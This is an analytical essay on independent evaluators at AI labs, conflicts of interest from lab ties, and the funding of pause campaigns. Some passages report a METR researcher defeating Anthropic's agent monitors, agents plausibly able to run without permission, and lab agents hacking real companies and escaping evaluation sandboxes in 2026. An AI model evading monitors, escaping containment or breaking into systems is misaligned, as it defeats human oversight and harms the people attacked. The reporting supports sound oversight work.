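### Anthropic's rule for outside reviewers

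A responsible scaling policy is more believable if someone outside the company checks whether the company follows it. The version Anthropic published in February 2026 recommends that leading AI companies pay independent bodies to review their safety claims. According to Transformer, it also requires that these reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. A nonprofit that owned Anthropic shares would not qualify.

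Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the policy, raised the concern on LessWrong that many Anthropic employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and "could be a major source of donations" to nonprofits that might serve as reviewers. On a narrow reading of the rule, a nonprofit that got half its budget from these employees would still pass, as long as it owned no Anthropic shares and had no contract with the company.

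Karnofsky deserves some credit for saying this openly. A strict rule would also have a drawback, because few organisations have the skills to review a frontier lab, and Anthropic employees are likely to support many of them. In October Anthropic described a broader standard for evaluators working inside the company. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that these evaluators should have no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. This standard may not cover money from employees acting as private donors. It is also unclear how an evaluator could avoid depending operationally on a lab that lends it a desk and equipment and gives it access to internal tools.

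### Evaluators inside the labs

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Amodei said evaluators should be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Later that month both companies and four others signed a White House accord that included independent evaluation. The accord is voluntary and doesn't explain how the reviews should work, so the labs choose their own evaluators and negotiate the terms with them.

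Anthropic first chose the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture therefore has money, access and a commercial partnership at stake. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the labs they assess, but Accenture has such business with Anthropic. Nonprofits would use their own funds, which removes the fee but leaves charitable donors paying to inspect some of the world's most valuable companies.

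Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. OpenAI replied that it did not want to approve the full text of reports and would only redact confidential information. Anthropic said the claim did not describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own conclusions and decide what to publish. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. This gives a new evaluator a strong reason to be agreeable, since it must earn Anthropic's trust before it can publish without permission.

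The terms Anthropic announced for METR on 15 October were much better. Anthropic's staff may share information with METR's team almost as they would with a colleague who works on risk. The exceptions include customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers and the design of the models, though Anthropic says it will generally try to share design details when they matter enough. If METR thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed. METR also keeps the team's work from its other staff, including those who work with Anthropic on different projects.

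OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall well short of Altman's promise.

| Lab and evaluator | Work | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic and METR | Six people assess risks, incidents and company practices | Anthropic has no veto but can redact narrow categories set in advance |
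| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against OpenAI | Apollo publishes two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Transluce spends six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own safety tests | Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
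| OpenAI and Goodfire | Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Goodfire publishes some of them |

OpenAI also agreed to let METR look for misbehaviour in its largest training run of a particular kind, and acknowledged that this was narrower than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz notes that the evaluators have no access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages and can speak only to certain people. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

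Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. The restriction is a sensible protection against gossip, but an employee's word may be the only evidence that managers ignored a safety rule.

Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). OpenAI disputed this. Both sides have an interest in their own version, and the public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders.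 If so, evaluators working inside the company will learn less from its staff, whatever the evaluators' contracts allow.

### What access has produced

Labs and evaluators defend these compromises by arguing that outsiders could not otherwise learn what happens inside the labs. The best example is METR's study of how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents in February and March 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the study concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without permission, but could not have hidden a large operation from an active investigation. Nobody could have reached that conclusion by testing the versions on sale, and METR says its access let it state the agents' limits without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

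As part of that work, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the software that monitors its AI agents for serious misbehaviour. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, so the result was less alarming than it first appears. In October METR reported on a similar exercise at OpenAI, which also revealed new weaknesses. Both labs let METR disclose that their monitoring had weaknesses.

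Access does produce findings that no outsider could obtain, and several of them embarrassed the labs. That is a good reason for evaluators to accept a non-disclosure agreement or a limited right of redaction, but not a lab's veto over their conclusions, since METR's October terms with Anthropic offer deep access without one. Those terms are new, though, and neither side has yet had to apply them to a finding that might stop a release.

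Access also has limits that better contracts won't remove. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to learn much from test results about how a model behaves outside the test. Evaluators also have far more to read than a small team can manage. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams of examiners who draw on decades of established practice, while Anthropic has six people from METR. Bank examiners also have legal authority, and a bank cannot ask them to leave.

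## Do organisations with lab ties criticise labs less?

Nobody appears to have compared how often AI safety organisations with and without lab ties criticise the labs. People who think ties have made the field less critical of labs and people who deny it are both relying on weaker evidence.

The most direct evidence comes from METR, which admitted that wanting labs to keep calling in outsiders affected some judgement calls in its report on the Hugging Face attack, but that covers one document by one evaluator. Comparing how several groups reacted to the same event covers more organisations, though it can't easily separate the effect of a tie from that of a group's existing beliefs. Most of the public argument so far has consisted of testimony from people in the field and a list of examples. Testimony is less reliable than these comparisons because people are often guessing at others' motives,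 and a list is the least reliable because whoever compiles it decides what to include.

### The testimony about Open Philanthropy

In 2024 Michael Dickens, who writes about effective altruism, said he felt that people could not trust Open Philanthropy to do a good job on AI safety. He thought it was reluctant to stop companies that he believed were hastening human extinction, or to fund anyone who tried. He also pointed out that Dustin Moskovitz had money in Anthropic, that Open Philanthropy's staff might profit from faster AI progress, and that leaders of Open Philanthropy and Anthropic were friends. He suspected that friendships were often a bigger conflict of interest than money.

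Moskovitz's investment and the friendships were real, but Dickens gave no example of anyone at Open Philanthropy, or anyone it funded, softening criticism of a lab.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that he thought Open Philanthropy had once been very anxious about people criticising labs but had since become more reasonable. He said it was fairly relaxed about criticism of OpenAI, because their relations had collapsed after the attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023 and it had no goodwill left there to protect. He considered criticising Anthropic still "slightly risky". He said a grantee could safely mix praise with criticism, but would be unwise to say that Anthropic was harming the world or ought to stop.

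Habryka warned that he was speculating. He was confident about the broad trends but thought he was more likely than usual to be wrong, because people who carefully manage their reputations leave room to deny what they are doing. This is a fair point, but it also makes the theory hard to disprove, since the theory predicts an absence of evidence.

Habryka was not a neutral witness, because he believed that his nonprofit, Lightcone, could no longer get money from Open Philanthropy. This may have given him a grievance, though it also meant he had less to lose by speaking. He also guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that Open Philanthropy would turn down Redwood Research if it applied at that time. In November 2025 the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, gave Redwood $36 million. It may have changed its mind in between, but Habryka's account of its preferences should probably be treated as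 an informed outsider's guess.

Another participant in the discussion said that people close to Open Philanthropy habitually checked with others before saying or doing anything. This person also thought they were more willing to criticise someone for acting than for failing to act. If so, a researcher could drop a criticism of a lab because colleagues doubted it, without any funder being involved. The same participant thought that the difference partly reflected sincere beliefs. Open Philanthropy's staff seemed to think that AI could turn out in many ways and that Anthropic might simply solve the technical problem, and people who believe that have less reason to attack Anthropic.

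### The reply and its list of examples

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance and policy grants at Open Philanthropy, rejected the idea that it protects labs. "I think frontier AI companies are creating enormous risks to humanity," he wrote. He called their safety and security precautions inadequate and said that people should criticise specific reckless behaviour. He said several grantees regularly did so in official communications, but he thought this happened too rarely. A nervous grantee could quote his statement back to Open Philanthropy, which makes it more useful than a private reassurance.

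Habryka thought the risk lay instead with Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, which paid for most of the grants that Open Philanthropy's staff recommended. He accepted that the staff were happy to work with their own critics, but guessed that this was much less true of Good Ventures and that a group could lose its grant by publicly criticising Moskovitz. Muehlhauser acknowledged that some organisations might prefer funders without Open Philanthropy's past or present links to AI companies.

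Muehlhauser then posted a list, compiled by a colleague, of times Open Philanthropy staff and grantees had criticised frontier labs. He called it a convenience sample, meaning that it was made up of examples that were easy to find. Of its 32 entries, 29 were posts on X. The others were an essay on Anthropic's interpretability research, an open letter that several grantees had signed, and a 2024 scorecard of the labs with several grantees among its graders. Habryka questioned some of the names. Muehlhauser withdrew two posts by journalists at Future Perfect, a section of Vox, because Open Philanthropy had never funded it.

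That leaves 27 posts from 16 accounts. Six came from Adam Gleave, who runs the research nonprofit FAR AI.

A list like this can't establish how often people criticise labs, because it leaves out the times they said nothing. Suppose 400 staff and grantees each had five good opportunities to criticise a lab in 2024. Thirty criticisms out of 2,000 opportunities would be a rate of 1.5%. If only 40 of those people ever commented on labs in public, and each had one good opportunity, the same 30 criticisms would be a rate of 75%. Even an accurate rate would mean little without a comparable rate for people with no lab ties. The list does show that some people funded by Open Philanthropy criticise labs, but Habryka hadn't denied that.

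OpenAI seems to have been the main target, judging by the dates of the 27 posts, which X encodes in each post's identification number. Thirteen date from between 17 May and 6 June 2024, when OpenAI's departure agreements were in the news. Another eight date from between 25 September and 1 October, when OpenAI's chief technology officer resigned and the press reported a plan to end its nonprofit's control of the company. Only the essay names Anthropic in its title, and it concerns the quality of some research.

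This fits Habryka's claim that OpenAI had become a safe target but doesn't confirm it, because OpenAI also gave people a lot to criticise that year. None of the posts is from before the board crisis, but a colleague collecting recent examples at the end of 2024 might have produced such a list even if grantees had been just as outspoken in 2022.

### OpenAI's departure agreements

When OpenAI's departure agreements became public in May 2024, people funded by Open Philanthropy quickly joined the criticism. Some of them risked very little. For example, two posts on Muehlhauser's list came from Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind, a rival of OpenAI.

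Anthropic's clauses, which came to light a few weeks later, offer a better test. Somebody could find out in an afternoon which of the 16 accounts on the list had criticised OpenAI's agreements and how many of those also criticised Anthropic's, but nobody seems to have done this. The comparison would need to allow for Anthropic's terms being milder.

### Anthropic's new scaling policy

Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its responsible scaling policy allows a better comparison between groups, because many people reacted to the same text. The old policy committed Anthropic to pause if its models were about to become more capable than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic dropped that commitment in the new policy, arguing that a company that stopped alone would let less careful rivals take the lead.

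METR needs Anthropic's cooperation for much of its work. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reports that METR's director, Chris Painter, liked the new emphasis on reporting risks openly but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect. Without a fixed point at which it had to stop, Anthropic would accept a little more danger at each step.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, published a longer assessment, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by two of its researchers, Williams and Freund, who were speaking for themselves. They write that their first reaction was "rather negative" but became more positive as they studied the policy. They still thought that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. But they had never really expected the company to pause, and the old policy had already let Anthropic lower its safeguards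 if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. On balance, they preferred an honest retreat to a promise that Anthropic would not keep.

Williams and Freund explain which facts moved them from a negative view to a positive one, so readers can judge their reasons on the merits. Someone looking for capture could cite the change as evidence, but people also change their minds when they read a long document carefully.

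Several people were harsher. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for admitting the change in advance, but concludes that the company broke promises people had relied on. Eliezer Yudkowsky said he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. Habryka thought the old version was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wanted people to hold the company to account for breaking its word. He also thought Anthropic should stop building more capable models and campaign for a pause, though not because of the old policy.

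Others in the field approved of the change. A researcher who posts as davidad argued that by 2026 racing was the right strategy, and not only for making a profit, because a multilateral slowdown was no longer plausible. Sam Bowman of Anthropic endorsed part of his argument.

The reactions match lab ties to some extent, but they match people's earlier views just as well. METR, which needs access, was the mildest critic, and Yudkowsky, who told Anthropic to stop, has opposed the company for years. But Yudkowsky has also long believed that only a halt would help, and METR was set up to measure risks, not to campaign. Knowing who had a tie therefore adds little to a prediction of what each would say.

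The episode also gives an example of social pressure against criticism. Before the revision, someone complained that the old policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, answered that the conditions were very clear and that he was disappointed in such "exceedingly lazy takes". Habryka said he had found such rebukes routine. A junior researcher who is rebuked in public by a respected colleague may keep the next doubt private, even if no grant is at stake.

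### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, which wants AI development to slow down, provides a rough baseline in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Grades follow the American scale, from 0 points for an F to 4 for an A.

| Lab | Overall grade | Score | Grade for existential safety |
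| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |

The panel thought that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, and told Anthropic to reverse the change it had made in February. It also criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements". Anthropic still came first overall, so a group that treats it a little more gently than OpenAI may just be responding to how the two companies behave. But the gap of 0.38 points between them would not explain why a group excused in Anthropic what it condemned in OpenAI.

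The Future of Life Institute is an imperfect example of an organisation without lab ties. One of its founders, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first funding round. Its panels also overlap with the groups that critics call captured. Open Philanthropy grantees helped grade the labs in 2024, and Robert Trager, a member of the 2026 panel, also has a post at GovAI. The panel's demand that Anthropic restore its pause commitments was blunter than anything Williams and Freund asked for, so people connected to the same research group can endorse quite different verdicts.

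The Future of Life Institute averages the panel's grades and keeps the individual ones confidential. If it published them along with each reviewer's funding and jobs, readers could see whether reviewers with a tie to a lab graded that lab more generously. This would take little effort and provide some evidence, although seven reviewers are too few for a firm answer, and some might grade differently if they knew that labs and funders would see their grades.

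### The security incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of real companies during tests. METR and Redwood Research could examine the Hugging Face attack in detail only because OpenAI gave them access. In this case, a lab tie led to better criticism than outsiders could have written.

Some of the criticism came from inside the labs. Fortune (2026) reported in September that an Anthropic researcher had resigned, warning that AI companies were gambling with lives. It also reported that the hacks had alarmed many researchers at the labs. One Anthropic researcher it quoted mentioned models "from multiple developers" that had "hacked their way out of secure evaluation environments". An employee who spreads the blame over several developers may just be describing the facts, since more than one lab was at fault, but it is also more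 comfortable than naming the managers who ran their own company's tests.

The Future of Life Institute had stopped collecting evidence for its index before these incidents, so its grades can't be used for comparison. A fair comparison would need the official statements of perhaps 30 organisations in the weeks after OpenAI's disclosure and after Anthropic's, and a record of which organisations said nothing.

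### How far the criticism goes

Counting criticisms can mislead because some matter much more to a lab than others. In a GovAI article, Williams and Freund give six reasons to be concerned about Anthropic's new policy and five to be more positive. Habryka says in one sentence that Anthropic should stop scaling. By that count the GovAI article is six times as critical, but Anthropic could address every concern in it and still train its next model on schedule, whereas it would no longer be a frontier lab if it took Habryka's advice.

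Critics can target a piece of evidence, a safeguard, a broken promise, or the decision to build frontier AI at all. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examines evidence, which it finds "generally clearly represented" with some gaps. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also examines evidence and objects to a survey of just 16 staff. The Future of Life Institute's panel went further by asking Anthropic to restore a commitment that might force it to pause.

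Habryka said in 2024 that critics could safely mix praise and criticism, provided they took no controversial overall position on whether Anthropic should exist. Painter's comments in 2026 and the GovAI assessment both match that description well. But a person who believes that a policy is half good would also write a mixed review. Evidence for Habryka's view would be someone saying in private that Anthropic should stop and in public that its risk reports need more detail.

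An organisation's job also limits how far its criticism goes. METR's reviews are useful because Anthropic's opponents and defenders can both rely on them, and a review that ended with a call to shut the company down would lose the defenders. Even the Future of Life Institute varies its tone. In its index, the institute lists improvements for each company and does not tell Anthropic to stop, but Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes its chair, Max Tegmark, as saying that AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff". A reader who saw only the index would take the institute for a moderate critic.

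Lab ties might still limit what organisations criticise. Those with ties might criticise labs as often as anybody else, and in more detail, but hardly ever question whether the labs should be doing what they do. A simple count of criticisms would miss this. The published reactions to Anthropic's policy are consistent with that pattern, but they are equally consistent with most people in the field honestly not wanting Anthropic to stop.

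### A study that could measure the effect

Economists have tested a similar charge in American politics. Federal agencies must publish proposed rules and accept public comments, and they often assume that nonprofits speak independently of business. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) matched comments submitted since 2003 with tax records of grants from foundations linked to large companies. A nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if that company's foundation had funded it the previous year. The researchers compared each pair of company and nonprofit with itself in other years, so a permanent shared interest can't explain the increase.

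The content of a nonprofit's comments was also closest to its donor's in the year after a grant. The researchers checked that the nonprofit and donor were not using similar words to express opposite opinions.

The nonprofits may have been selling their support, or companies may have given money just when a nonprofit happened to agree with them, so that it could afford to speak. Bertrand and colleagues can't rule out the second explanation, though it requires companies to time their grants very precisely. They add that even in that case, a regulator who didn't know about the money would be misled. The equivalent explanations in AI safety are fear of losing money and selection, and a study of safety groups would have the same trouble telling them apart.

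A study of AI safety organisations should start from a list of events, because a collection of statements would leave out the organisations that stayed silent. The researchers would choose perhaps 20 events in advance, such as a weakened policy, a security breach or a late safety report, and record whether each organisation criticised the lab within a month of each event. They would then remove names, logos and other clues to authorship from the statements and have at least two people grade each one for severity and target. The blinding would sometimes fail, because a grader who knows the field can recognise a METR report from its methods.

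The grading also has to reflect the size of the work, so that a one-line critical post counts for less than a critical review that took three people a month. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, which tried to count the labs' research output, describes treating every output as an identical unit as its biggest fault.

Each organisation that acquires a lab tie would then need a counterpart of similar size in the same line of work that doesn't acquire one. The table uses invented numbers to show how the comparison would work. In it, 20 groups start receiving money from Anthropic shareholders and 20 matched groups do not. The percentages are the share of events after which the groups publicly criticised the lab involved.

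| Groups and lab | Before the tie | After the tie | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New tie to Anthropic, criticising Anthropic | 40% | 24% | −16 |
| No tie, criticising Anthropic | 50% | 46% | −4 |
| New tie to Anthropic, criticising OpenAI | 45% | 42% | −3 |
| No tie, criticising OpenAI | 50% | 51% | +1 |

In the later period, groups with a tie criticised Anthropic 22 percentage points less often than the others (24% against 46%). A 10-point gap already existed before they received the money, presumably because of what they believed. Criticism then fell by 16 points among groups with a tie and by 4 points among the others, perhaps because the company behaved better. Subtracting the 4-point fall from the 16-point fall leaves 12 points that might be due to the tie.

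The groups with a new tie also became gentler towards OpenAI, by 4 points relative to the others, which could mean they were growing less critical of labs in general. Subtracting those 4 points leaves an 8-point shift specific to Anthropic. A careful study would report the Anthropic figure both before and after this subtraction, because money from one lab's shareholders could make a group kinder to every lab.

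This method assumes that both sets of groups would have changed in the same way without the money. The assumption fails if donors choose groups whose criticism is already softening. Researchers can check for this by looking at several earlier years to see whether the decline began before the first grant. They should also make the same comparison for the most severe criticism separately. A group might go on criticising Anthropic after 40% of events but stop saying that it should halt, and a single overall percentage would not show that change.

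The small sample is a bigger problem. With 20 groups on each side and 10 events in each period, every percentage in the table would rest on 200 observations. Even if the observations were independent, the 12-point effect would have a margin of error of about 13 points, so the study could not rule out an effect of zero. The field may not contain enough organisations for a much larger sample, although researchers could add more events or follow individual people as well as organisations.

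They would also have to find the ties. In a study of research on social media, Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared the published CVs of journal editors with public records of company funding. The public records showed only 14% of the years in which the editors had received company funding. Of the papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had at least one author with a tie recent enough to disclose. If ties in AI safety were missed in the same way, many groups in the "no tie" rows would belong in the other rows, and a real effect would look smaller.

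The most important organisations may have no suitable independent counterpart to be compared with. In the social media study, researchers with six or more papers in the leading journals almost always had a company tie, so there were hardly any prominent independent researchers to compare them with. Similarly, no organisation without access to the labs does the same work as METR. The method would work best for policy groups and research nonprofits, which can do their work without a lab's permission.

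Most of the money from Anthropic's flotation has yet to reach any charity, so researchers have an unusual chance to measure how much groups criticise labs before it arrives. The baseline should begin before the founders announced their pledges, in case groups are already adjusting to gifts they expect.

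## Who funds campaigns for a pause or slowdown?

PauseAI Global, which organises protests against the development of frontier AI, got about $1.5 million in 2026 from two early investors in Anthropic. The Survival and Flourishing Fund names Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz as the donors and lists two amounts, $1,017,000 and $480,000, apparently in that order. Tallinn gave PauseAI's German branch another $38,000. These sums are small by the standards of AI safety funding, but they don't fit the theory that investors in a lab won't fund campaigns against it.

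### What the campaign groups receive

PauseAI US, a separate organisation run by Holly Elmore, has had much less, as far as public records show. Near the end of 2024, Elmore told the Effective Altruism Forum in *AMA* (2024) that her group had enough money only until the end of the year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given the group several early grants, and she was surprised to get nothing in the fund's main round. Grantable's *Pauseai Us*, which draws on American tax filings, lists one grant of $100,000 in 2024, meant to cover the first half of 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) adds $200,000, published in May 2026. The group's budget was probably larger than this, since tax filings appear late and Grantable doesn't cover gifts from individuals.

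ControlAI lobbies politicians in Britain, North America and elsewhere for an international ban on superintelligence. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by its leaders Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, explains what ControlAI would do with $50 million a year, but not what it spends now or who pays for it. ControlAI had fewer than 15 staff in 2025. It asks for gifts of at least $100,000 and says it can't yet handle smaller ones, so it presumably relies on a few wealthy donors. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, reports that ControlAI was trying to raise £1 million around the end of 2025 and had disclosed no major funders. ControlAI criticises others for a lack of candour, so it is fair to ask whether any of its donors own shares in a lab or a lab's competitor, but outsiders can't check without knowing who the donors are.

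The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists up to $1,607,000 from Tallinn for MIRI. Of this, $1,392,000 was a pledge to match other donations, so MIRI had to raise money elsewhere to collect it. The fund's 2026 list has no grant for MIRI's own work, although MIRI is handling the money for two research projects on it.

The Future of Life Institute both campaigns and gives grants. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave it between $100,000 and $250,000 a year from 2017 to 2020 and lists no later grants. Those grants ended about three years before the institute's open letter calling for a pause, so the letter can't be why they stopped. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the institute a very large amount of cryptocurrency, so it doesn't need money from Coefficient Giving or from lab shareholders.

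### How this compares with research and other policy work

The grants above to MIRI and the PauseAI groups come to about $3.4 million over roughly two years, if MIRI collected all its matching money. That is a minimum, because it excludes individual donors and everything ControlAI has raised. But Coefficient Giving gave 17 times as much in two grants to the research organisations Redwood Research and Epoch AI.

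| Recipient | Main work | Recent grant | Money from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PauseAI Global | Protests and campaigning | $1.5 million (2026) | Tallinn and Moskovitz |
| PauseAI US | Protests and campaigning | $0.2 million (2026) | Future of Life Institute |
| MIRI | Arguing for a halt | Up to $1.6 million (2025) | Tallinn |
| METR | Testing models | Up to $2.2 million (2026) | Tallinn |
| Epoch AI | Tracking AI progress | $22.7 million (2026) | Coefficient Giving |
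| Redwood Research | Technical safety | $36 million (2025) | Coefficient Giving |

Epoch AI's *Support us* shows that Coefficient Giving has given Epoch almost $48 million since 2022, which illustrates how much a research group can raise from a single funder. This doesn't mean that Coefficient Giving was paying for the case against a pause, because Epoch's work is useful to people on every side of that argument.

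The campaign groups also get a small share of the money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the funder friendliest to them. The grants on its 2026 list total about $63 million, including matching pledges, and the PauseAI groups received 2.4% of that. In 2025 the fund recommended $34.3 million, 86% of it for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). PauseAI and ControlAI were not on that year's list, but about 13% of the total went to MIRI and three groups that press for rules on AI: the AI Policy Institute ($1,635,000), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund ($772,000) and Encode ($516,000).

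Policy research gets much more money than campaigning. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran a lobbying group called the Center for AI Policy, wrote in 2025 that Open Philanthropy alone was giving more than $100 million a year to AI governance. He estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. He was arguing for more advocates, and people could reasonably disagree about how to classify someone who both writes papers and briefs politicians. Still, the publicly disclosed grants also show more money going to research than to campaigning.

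### Holly Elmore's charge against Coefficient Giving

Transformer reports that Elmore has publicly accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund PauseAI US "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient Giving does have personal and financial links to Anthropic, but Elmore doesn't appear to have published the kind of evidence needed to support her claim about motive, such as an email, a staff member's account, or a pattern in the grants that nothing else explains. In an online discussion, another critic passed on complaints from a few unnamed people that Open Philanthropy had made it harder to advocate for safety policies, out of concern for Anthropic. When someone asked for an example, the critic asked other readers whether they had any.

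Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy had responded in general terms to accusations of this kind in 2024. He said his team turned down the vast majority of possible grants, often because it was the wrong funder for the work or had other priorities that quarter. Outsiders therefore couldn't infer the reason from the refusal alone, he said, and most of the guesses he had heard were wrong. His team had mostly paid to train people and produce basic knowledge because it was so unsure how large the risks were and what would reduce them. He also said that groups it supported regularly proposed policies that nearly all the frontier labs opposed.

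On this account, Open Philanthropy might have turned down PauseAI US even if Anthropic had never existed, because a funder that doesn't know which policy would work has a reason to avoid a group committed to one. But Muehlhauser was asking people to trust reasons they couldn't see. He was probably right that outsiders guess badly, but they have to guess because funders rarely explain themselves. His answer also doesn't settle whether links to Anthropic affected how uncertain his team felt about a pause.

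The 2026 grants are evidence against one version of Elmore's charge, that Moskovitz won't let his money go to Anthropic's opponents. Besides the money for PauseAI Global, the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $3,011,000 for Lightcone Infrastructure, apparently from Moskovitz. Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, wants Anthropic to stop scaling and had guessed in 2024 that critics of Moskovitz might lose their grants. Lightcone got the largest of the roughly 70 grants that Moskovitz made through the fund. Habryka also announced a new grantmaking fund in 2026 with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

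These grants don't need approval from Coefficient Giving's staff, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund has its own evaluators. Moskovitz may have been willing to fund campaigning that his usual advisers would not recommend. PauseAI Global's $480,000 was less than 2% of the roughly $29 million he seems to have given through the fund that year.

### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy wanted Congress to pass binding safety rules. It didn't campaign for a pause, but it is relevant here because Green-Lowe published the letters in which funders turned it down. The Center developed policy proposals, met congressional staff and had begun to build public support. By June 2025 it couldn't pay anyone and had stopped work. Green-Lowe suggested that it had cost donors about $2 million.

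Five institutions had refused to support the Center: Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Macroscopic Ventures. Open Philanthropy, which gave the most detail, praised the Center's thinking on policy but doubted its "political aptitudes" and found its lobbying record better than expected but still not strong enough. Open Philanthropy also said that it set an especially high bar for lobbying groups, because gifts to them are politically sensitive and get worse tax treatment, and that there were now several good advocacy organisations and too few donors. Longview replied that the Center was doing good work but that Longview had more promising options than its donors could fund.

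None of the letters mentions a lab, though a funder acting to protect Anthropic would be unlikely to say so. One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund was more informative, telling Green-Lowe of a worry that the Center was blurring together the dangers of unreliable AI and human extinction, and might give up its honesty for political influence. This is close to the opposite of what Elmore alleges, because the manager feared that the Center would be too timid about extinction. Green-Lowe replied with three recent articles in which the Center had discussed extinction openly.

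Another manager at the same fund had worked at the Center until February 2024. He told Green-Lowe that political advocacy in general seemed unpromising and that the Center wasn't getting the results he wanted. He never wrote down his objections in detail, though he repeatedly offered to. One of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators admitted knowing little about Washington and mainly deferring to people who did. If several evaluators consulted the same few people there, the five refusals may reflect far fewer than five independent judgements.

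In his 2025 series of essays, Green-Lowe argued that funders preferred research because most of their staff came from research. He counted four people with an academic style of work for every political advocate on their grantmaking teams. He suspected that friendships with researchers also subtly affected decisions. He didn't blame Anthropic, and the personal bias he suspected favours colleagues in research rather than the labs.

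For the last essay, he looked up the AI safety grantmakers at the same five institutions on LinkedIn and in their official biographies. He found nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation. Three had worked for a few years at ordinary nonprofits, and one had spent a decade raising money for them. He had sent the essay to the funders a week before publication so they could correct mistakes, and asked readers to tell him about anyone he had missed.

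Green-Lowe thought this inexperience explained why funders didn't use written scoring systems. For five years he had helped run grant competitions for homelessness services, in which applicants knew how many points each result could earn and could see everyone's scores. When he asked a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund about formal criteria, the manager doubted that any functional fund in the world had them, and Green-Lowe then listed several foundations that do.

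His evidence that the funders worked informally is good, but it doesn't show that they were wrong about his organisation. The Center might also have scored poorly under a written system because of its lobbying record, which was Open Philanthropy's complaint. Such a system might also have favoured research if its designers valued research more. He was defending an organisation he had led, and his figures for staff depend on where he drew the line between researchers and advocates. His most useful point is that funders who keep no written scores can't easily show that they treated an unwelcome applicant fairly, even when they did.

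### An investor who funds Anthropic's opponents

Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, and he wants governments to restrict AI. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists speed limits, off-switches and committees with veto power among the measures he wants to support. According to Longterm Wiki, he has worried about the danger of AI since reading Eliezer Yudkowsky's work in 2009, and he invests in AI companies so that he can argue for safety from the inside. The wiki puts his giving in 2024 at about $51 million.

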